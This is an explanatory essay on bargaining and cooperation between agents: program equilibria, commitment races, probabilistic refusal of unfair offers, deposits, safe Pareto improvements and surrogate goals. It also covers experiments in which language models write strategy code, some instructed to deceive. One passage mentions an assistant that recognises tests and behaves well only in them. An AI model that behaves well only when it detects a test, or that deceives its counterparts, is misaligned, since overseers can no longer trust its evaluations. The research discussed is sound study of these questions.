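Full access to an opponent's code is rare, even between software agents. Oesterheld et al. (2023) therefore studied agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are from each other. They proved that a suitable measure can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency.

A simple example shows how similarity can discourage cheating. Each agent has a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each agent, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 0.8, each agent cooperates 80% of the time.

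Suppose one agent lowers its threshold to 0.7. Its rate of cooperation falls from 80% to 60%, partly because it is stricter and partly because the two agents now look different. That difference also lowers its opponent's rate from 80% to 70%. The agent avoids the cost of cooperating in 20% of encounters but loses the benefit of its opponent's cooperation in 10%. It is therefore no better off if that benefit is at least twice the cost, as in the cap exchange. The same argument works for any shared threshold up to 1, so the agents could settle on cooperating always, half the time or hardly ever.

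This mechanism fails if an agent can look similar while behaving differently. Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version. If each party could replace its program with one that takes any other action and still looks the same to its opponent, then programs that don't randomise can produce only outcomes that were already pure equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both parties defect. An assistant that recognises tests and behaves well only in them is a practical example of an agent that can look the same while behaving differently.

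They also calculated how eight programs would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. With full transparency, the equilibria included full cooperation, full defection and a mixture in which both parties cooperated 11/18 of the time. They also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, though the figure was 97.5% when they expanded the set to ten programs. When they limited what programs could learn about each other, cooperation generally increased with transparency, except in narrow ranges where transparency was low. These results depend on the programs included. The game also has an obvious cooperative outcome that treats both sides equally, so the simulations cannot show whether transparency helps parties who disagree about how to divide a surplus.

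An opponent's code may also leave out private information, such as the opponent's costs. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have studied programs that reveal such information only if the other program will respond in an agreed way. This can be useful when proving strength would also expose a weakness.

In the earlier crisis over a resource worth 100, a country with low war costs can expect 40 from fighting. Suppose it can prove that its costs are low only by revealing its defence plans, and that revealing them would lower its expected payoff from war to 25. Its opponent could then demand 75. The country would rather stay silent and fight, although war is also worth only 40 to its opponent. But it could use a program that reveals the plans only if the opponent's program cannot then demand more than 55. The country would get 45 and its opponent 55, so both would do better than in a war.

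DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for this setting and gave conditions under which the parties can avoid all waste from private information. As in Tennenholtz's theorem, many different agreements are possible.

### Committing before looking

As with one-sided simulation, a bargainer that learns its opponent's choice can become the follower, so it may do better to commit first. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo described how this could lead to a commitment race, in which agents hurry to commit before they have learned about each other or thought carefully about what to demand.

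Suppose each agent can either look at the other's decision procedure first or blindly commit to demanding 80. If both look, they settle on 50 each. If only one looks, it accepts 20. If neither looks, they make incompatible demands and get nothing. Committing blindly is better if the chance that the other will look is above 40%. In the mixed equilibrium, each commits blindly 60% of the time, so they fail to agree 36% of the time. Each averages 32, compared with 50 if both had looked.

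DiGiovanni (2026) models this race in more detail. Before bargaining starts, each agent can commit to a complete program or only to part of one, for instance by ruling out any share below 50. It can also open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or spend time developing better programs. Bargaining starts once both know which program the other has chosen. The programs then output their demands and what they will do if those demands are incompatible.

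An agent might protect itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of its opponent's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a program that insists on an equal split but cannot yet prove that she is committed to it. Like Schelling's bargainer who could not receive messages, she can discourage Bob from committing to a demand of 80 by showing him that she would not learn of it. But Bob may close his channel too, and both may then commit to demands they would have avoided if they had known more.

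Letting programs read each other does not necessarily solve this problem. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, or he could submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. Alice then has a reason to demand more from anyone who uses either method. Suppose she would demand 50 if Bob had committed without looking, and 70 if he had looked. If Bob looks, he is sure to get 30. Demanding 50 without looking gets him 50 if he has judged Alice correctly and nothing if he has not, so he does better not to look if he is more than 60% sure of his judgment.

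DiGiovanni concludes that such agents may not play a Nash equilibrium, because each has a reason to avoid the information that would make its beliefs about the other correct. Capable agents might still learn what to expect from past dealings, if those were similar enough. Huck and Müller's leaders learned how followers reacted, but they played the same game several times. A rare dispute with very high stakes may be too different from earlier ones for the agents to learn much from them.

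### Weak commitments and different ways of reasoning

DiGiovanni's model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. He accepts that these assumptions are unrealistic, but doesn't expect that to change which remedies for conflict are most promising. His main example is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave neither side worse off.

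The example of the defence plans partly supports him. Suppose the opponent commits to demand no more than 55, but would demand 75 if the commitment failed. The country with low war costs would get 45 if the commitment held and 25 if it failed. War is worth 40 to that country, so revealing the plans is still better than war if the commitment is more than 75% reliable. If the opponent instead committed to demand no more than 50, the commitment would only have to be more than 60% reliable. Conditional disclosure therefore remains useful when commitments are imperfect, though the terms may have to change.

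But if the commitment is too unreliable, the country will reveal nothing. Better terms may not help, because a more generous commitment is also more tempting to break. Imperfect commitments can also cause conflict, as the slight chance of failure did in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. DiGiovanni may be right about which remedies deserve attention, but how well they work could depend heavily on the assumptions he sets aside.

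A more optimistic view is that commitment races will not be a problem because highly capable agents will converge on the same decision procedure. Each could then make a fair demand, knowing that the other would reach a compatible one. This would work for two exact copies in a symmetrical dispute, since both would demand half.

DiGiovanni doubts that convergence would go far enough. Agents with the same decision theory could still describe a dispute differently, notice different evidence or reason with different shortcuts. They might also disagree about what division is fair. In the earlier example where conceding a unit cost one party 3 and the other 1, Muthoo's model gave the first party about 67 and Dutta's gave it 75 when the costs were very high. If the first party followed Dutta's rule and the second followed Muthoo's, they would demand 75 and 33, which add up to 108. Each would have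 chosen the rule that favoured it and have a respectable argument for its demand, and capability alone would not give either a reason to switch.

### Language models that play with visible code

Early entries in tournaments for programs that can read each other's code made poor use of this ability. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models can now write and interpret programs.

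In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They asked 12 models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they hid the names of the strategies and 84% when they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Models were less accurate with programs that made random choices.

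Alice could tolerate an error rate of up to about 14% in her checks on Bobble's assistant. As a rough comparison, the best model's error rate was 12% with hidden names and 16% with scrambled code. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but an opponent who wanted to deceive the reader might write more confusing code.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The agents submitted new programs ten times, and could read their opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Each pair of programs played for ten rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect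 coins on a grid and can take their opponent's coins.

The agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. All three kinds did best against agents told to avoid deception, but exploited them only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the results to simulate competition between the three kinds, those that simply maximised their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive kind.

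Visible code may not explain much of this cooperation. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies like tit for tat, which need only the opponent's past moves. However, the agents did react to each other's code between matches. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first match as showing no response to the opponent's previous program. A comparison with agents that could not see code would help separate the effect of seeing code from that of repeated play. Agents also may not converge on one procedure, since different instructions led the same model to write very different programs in this experiment.

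Glass replaced code with short descriptions in ordinary language. In each round, one player read the other's strategy, then either split 60 units equally or took them all. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the two strategies and made the decision. Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Glass assumed that extra units become less valuable as a player gets more, so a half share was worth about five times as much to the player receiving it as to the player giving it up. The table shows the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring strategies.

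| Strategy | Strategies it shared with | Strategies that shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share only with those who would share with it | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Share only with cooperative strategies that do not reward takers | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Always share | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Always take | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The winning strategy contains the circular condition that Howard tried to avoid. When it played against itself, both sharing and taking fitted its description, and Claude chose to share, so the result depends partly on the interpreter's judgment. Being misread is also damaging in this game, because a player loses five times as much when its opponent doesn't share as it saves by not sharing.

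Agents may respond to similarity as well as to each other's strategies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. But the only choices in Glass's game are to split equally or take everything, so it cannot show what models would do if they could read each other's strategies but disagreed about what was fair.

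## Limiting losses against an opponent who can be neither trusted nor predicted

Few bargainers can read an opponent's strategy, and many have no reason to believe the opponent's promises. They can still limit their losses by sometimes refusing bad offers, by asking for security against cheating, or by agreeing beforehand on a less damaging way to handle disagreement.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

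A responder in the ultimatum game may think her fair share is 50 of the 100 units. If she accepts every lower offer, a proposer who knows this will offer her 1. If she refuses them all, she and a proposer who honestly thinks 49 is fair will both get nothing.

She can avoid both problems by accepting low offers with a certain probability. A proposer who offers 20 hopes to keep 80. If she accepts with a probability just under 50/80, or 62.5%, he expects slightly less than the 50 he could have had for certain by offering an even split. In general, she accepts a low offer of q with a probability just under 50/(100 − q).

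| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Surplus lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 83% | just under 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 20 | 62.5% | just under 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 51% | just under 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two agents each get 12 if they cooperate throughout a series of games and 8 if they never do. The first thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. Yudkowsky argued that the first agent can safely accept less than its fair share if the second also ends up with less than 12, for instance if the first gets 10 and the second 11. A reader suggested using chance instead. If the first agent accepts the 11–13 deal 80% of the time, the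 second averages 12 and gains nothing by asking for more.

Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, adds that the probability in this suggestion has to be slightly lower still, so that the greedy partner loses something. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, did this by raising the probability to the power of 1.01, which leaves a proposer who offers 20 with an average of 49.8. According to the same page, nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice.

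### Proposers who do not know the policy

A policy of refusal influences only proposers who know about it or can infer it. If a proposer assumes that everybody accepts 20 and offers that, the policy destroys 37.5 units on average. The proposer loses 30 of these, and the responder loses 7.5 without getting a better offer in return. A participant in the online debate *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) made the same point about a $10 game, where turning down $2 from a stranger who could not foresee the refusal just loses $2.

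As an illustration, suppose a share k of proposers know the responder's policy and make the offer that suits them best, while the rest always offer 20. A responder who accepts everything gets 1 from the informed proposers and 20 from the others. One who follows the rule gets 50 and 12.5. The rule is better for her if

50k + 12.5(1 − k) > k + 20(1 − k),

which means that k must be above about 13%. At that level the rule still wastes almost a third of the surplus, so a policy can be worthwhile for the responder while making the two parties poorer in total.

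Some proposers know how responders behave in general but not which kind they are facing. Yudkowsky imagines that most responders accept $3 out of $10 with a probability of 70%, which leaves the proposer an average of $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. A few "doves" accept $3 90% of the time. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, the proposer does best to offer everybody $3. Under Yudkowsky's own formula, which sets the acceptance rate at 71%, about one dove in 78 is enough to make $3 the best offer. In the figures he cites, real subjects accepted $3 only 45% of the time, and he suggests that this strictness may make sense where doves are common.

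The rule also assumes that a refusal ends the negotiation. If the proposer can try again, he might offer 10, which the responder accepts five times in nine, and then offer an even split if she refuses. He would average 72 this way. Samin proposes refusing every opening offer from someone likely to improve it, and applying the rule only to the final offer. But as a reader replied, a partner may return with a better offer because his alternative turned out worse than he expected, and the responder cannot easily tell this from a tactic.

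*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. An employee told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top performance rating, but that the chance of his staying would be 90% after an average rating and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die in private and stayed. He had offered to fix the random draw in advance in a form the company could check, but the company did not think this necessary. He ran a risk analytics team, and one commenter warned that in most workplaces he would have lost his colleagues' trust by making the announcement.

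### Partners with other ideas of fairness

The responder's policy is a threat by Schelling's definition, because once the offer has arrived she would rather take 20 than nothing. Participants in the 2026 debate asked how people who advise never giving in to threats could recommend this policy. Several answered that the difference depends on a standard of fairness, which cannot be derived from the payoffs alone.

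A responder who claims that 80 is her fair share can use the same rule. If she accepts 50 with a probability just under 20/50, the proposer's best option is to offer her 80. Yudkowsky replies that the proposer should randomise too. If he offers 80 a little less than 62.5% of the time and offers nothing otherwise, she averages less than 50, so her claim gains her nothing.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that this solves the problem. The rule protects a party only if its opponent chooses a policy in response to the rule or reasons similarly enough to adopt the same one. A responder who deliberately ignores the proposer's demands when setting her policy can hardly be confident that he isn't ignoring hers. This objection seems right, so the rule can limit losses when commitments clash but does not prevent clashes.

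Honest disagreement leads to smaller losses. Suppose Alice thinks a 60–40 split in her favour is fair, and Bob thinks they should split equally. If Alice makes a single offer of 40, Bob accepts five times in six, and they lose 17 units on average. They could lose less by agreeing that each gets, on average, the share the other considers fair, which is 50 for Alice and 40 for Bob. A lottery with a 50% chance of Alice's split, a 40% chance of Bob's and a 10% chance of no deal achieves this. The average loss is then 10 units, which is the amount in dispute.

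Armstrong proposed this outcome in reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post. Its weakness is that Alice loses nothing by exaggerating. If she claims that 70–30 is fair, Bob's share falls to 30 while hers stays at 50, so she can use the claim to hurt or threaten him. Yudkowsky's version reduces Alice's share slightly each time she raises her claim. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a formal version in which each party lists the outcomes it does not regard as exploitation, and they choose the best outcome on both lists. In one example, both players in a prisoner's dilemma think they are entitled to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each also reduces the payoff it allows the other slightly for every unit by which its own payoff falls short. They end up cooperating about 77% of the time, so they keep most of the gains even though both have a self-serving idea of fairness.

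### Partners who misstate their payoffs

The correct probability of refusal depends on what the other side would gain and lose. In Samin's example of a game of chicken, a driver gets 5 if only the other swerves, each gets 2 from a fair compromise, and each gets −100 from a crash. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, swerving 97% of the time is enough, because the 3% chance of a crash lowers his average to 1.85, which is less than the 2 he would get from the compromise.

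Now suppose that he would lose only 1 in a crash but has convinced the other driver that he would lose 100. She still swerves 97% of the time, and he averages 4.8. If she knew the truth, she would have to risk a crash half the time to make his commitment unprofitable, a risk she could hardly accept if she would still lose 100 in a crash. The rule therefore gives little protection against an opponent who does not mind conflict.

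Daniel Kokotajlo raised this problem in the discussion of Udell's *Abadarian Trades* (2022), which recommends using the rule to divide the gains from a trade. Another reader, Tom Shlomi, replied that other efficient methods have the same weakness, and that a bargainer can usually estimate what its partner wants when everything at stake has a price.

### Deposits, hostages and small steps

A deposit can stop an opponent from accepting a fair deal and then breaking it, which refusing bad offers cannot do. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed arrangements of this kind in 1983 and called them hostages.

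Suppose a client pays a workshop 60 in advance for a job that costs the workshop 40 to do. The workshop earns 20 if it does the job and 60 if it keeps the money without doing it, so it gains 40 by cheating. The workshop can remove this gain by giving a third party a deposit of at least 40, which it loses if it cheats. The client then only has to believe that the workshop prefers more money to less and that the third party will do its job, so he doesn't have to judge the workshop's character.

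The third party may make mistakes. Let s be the probability that a cheat loses the deposit and w the probability that an honest workshop loses it. A deposit of D then makes honesty worthwhile if

(s − w)D ≥ 40.

An honest workshop loses wD on average, which comes out of its profit of 20.

| Cheat loses the deposit | Honest workshop loses it | Smallest deposit that deters cheating | Honest workshop's average profit |
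|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 0% | 50 | 20 |
| 80% | 10% | 57 | 14 |
| 50% | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 20% | 133 | −7 |

If the workshop can raise the money, a larger deposit can make up for a third party that misses half of all cheats, but not for one that often punishes honest workshops. With these payoffs, the deal is worth making only if an honest workshop loses its deposit at most a third as often as a cheating one.

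If the client received the workshop's forfeited deposit, he would gain by falsely accusing the workshop. Williamson recognised this danger. The best hostage is therefore something that its owner values highly and its holder does not, so a family heirloom may work better than cash.

Splitting the exchange into small steps reduces the deposit needed. Suppose the client pays in ten instalments of 6, each for work that costs 4. The workshop can gain only 4 by cheating before the client stops paying. But if both know which instalment is the last, the workshop will cheat on it, so the client won't pay it. The ninth instalment then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. A deposit of 4 prevents this by removing the gain from cheating at the final step. An uncertain ending can also prevent it, without any deposit. If there is always at least a two-in-three chance of another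 instalment, the workshop can expect an average of at least two more, and the profit on those is at least the 4 it would gain by cheating. However, some exchanges can't be split up, such as building a bridge, which is of little use half finished, or revealing a secret, which can't be taken back.

### A less destructive way to disagree

When negotiations fail, the parties may be able to reduce the damage. Suppose two firms in a dispute each send a lawyer who either insists on a large share or yields. If both insist, the firms go to court.

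| | Lawyer B yields | Lawyer B insists |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A yields | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Lawyer A insists | 80, 20 | −20, −20 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each lawyer insists three times in seven. The firms go to court 18% of the time and average 37 each.

Replacing the lawsuit with a cheaper arbitration that leaves each firm with 10 makes both firms worse off, because the lawyers have less to fear from a clash and so insist more often. In the new mixed equilibrium, each lawyer insists three times in four, 56% of disputes go to arbitration, and the firms average only 27.5.

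To get around this problem, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed what they called a safe Pareto improvement. The firms agree to use arbitration, but each pays its lawyer as if arbitration were a lawsuit that left the firm with −20. The lawyers then face the same incentives as before and should insist just as often. But when they clash, each firm gets 10 instead of −20, which raises its average to about 43.

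The improvement is safe because the firms do not have to predict what their lawyers will do. Neither firm would be worse off than before, even if the lawyers always clashed or never did. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the advantage with a choice between letting two people play chicken and giving each of them $5. The better option there depends on which of chicken's several equilibria they would play, but a safe improvement can be compared with the original game without knowing this.

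The argument still needs an assumption about behaviour. For games without strictly dominated actions, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that if two games are the same apart from their labels, players will reach matching outcomes in both. A new game is then a safe improvement on the old one if every outcome that could occur in the old game corresponds to one in the new game that is at least as good for everybody, and at least one is strictly better. Lawyers who took arbitration less seriously than a lawsuit, whatever their pay, would break this assumption.

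Each firm must also be able to verify how the other pays its lawyer. Suppose firm A secretly tells its lawyer that arbitration is worth 10, while firm B keeps to the agreement. A's lawyer then does best by insisting every time, while B's still insists three times in seven. A averages 50 and B averages 16, less than half what B would have averaged with no agreement. A cheats by bargaining harder before arbitration, so B needs to confirm more than A's willingness to go to arbitration when the time comes.

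### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal given to an agent so that conflicts will damage something its owner does not really care about. Tobias Baumann proposed such goals as a defence against threats. Suppose an extortionist demands 100 from a shop and will otherwise destroy stock worth 1,000. The manager gives in 60% of the time, so the owner loses 460 on average. If the manager cared as much about a plaster statue worth 5 as about the stock, the extortionist could threaten the statue instead. The owner would then lose only 62 on average.

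This works only if the extortionist believes that the manager will pay as readily to save the statue as to save the stock. An owner could pretend that the manager cares about the statue and then ignore the threat. An extortionist who suspects this will go back to threatening the stock, so the owner has to prove that the surrogate goal is real.

A genuine surrogate goal can also attract threats. If destroying the stock would cost the extortionist 200, he would lose 20 on average by threatening it, so he would leave the shop alone. But if smashing the statue costs him only 50, he gains 40 by threatening it. The owner then loses 62 to a threat that nobody would otherwise have made. The substitution is safe only if carrying out the new threat costs the extortionist as much as carrying out the old one.

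### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer considered parties who cannot estimate how likely their representatives are to clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked whether parties who can estimate this, and who bargain through programs that read each other's code, would also choose a safe improvement. In their construction, each program has a default way of bargaining and a way to renegotiate. If the defaults lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs can renegotiate, they replace it with one that is better for both parties.

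DiGiovanni and his colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on its beliefs, a party always prefers a program that can renegotiate. The party is also willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the lawyers' game that payoff is 20, which a firm gets when only its own lawyer yields. Each firm can therefore count on at least 20, even if the two never agreed on a particular improvement. Renegotiation does not guarantee more.

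Much depends on the conditions on beliefs. Roughly, a party has to believe that its willingness to renegotiate will not lead the other side to bargain harder. If both firms' defaults stay the same, a minimum of 20 raises each firm's average from 37 to about 44. But if both know about the minimum before they choose their defaults, the result changes. Against a firm that yields, insisting brings 80 and yielding brings 50. Against a firm that insists, either choice brings 20. Both therefore insist, and each gets 20, well below the 37 they averaged when a clash meant going to court.

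DiGiovanni pointed out a similar danger in 2023, in Yudkowsky's procedure for moving step by step from each party's idea of fairness towards a compromise. A party that expects its opponent to back down from a damaging conflict may decline to take part, because removing the risk of conflict would encourage the opponent to demand more. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but to believe that promise, the party would have to verify what the opponent would have demanded if it had expected no renegotiation. A program's code does not show how its author would have written it in other circumstances.
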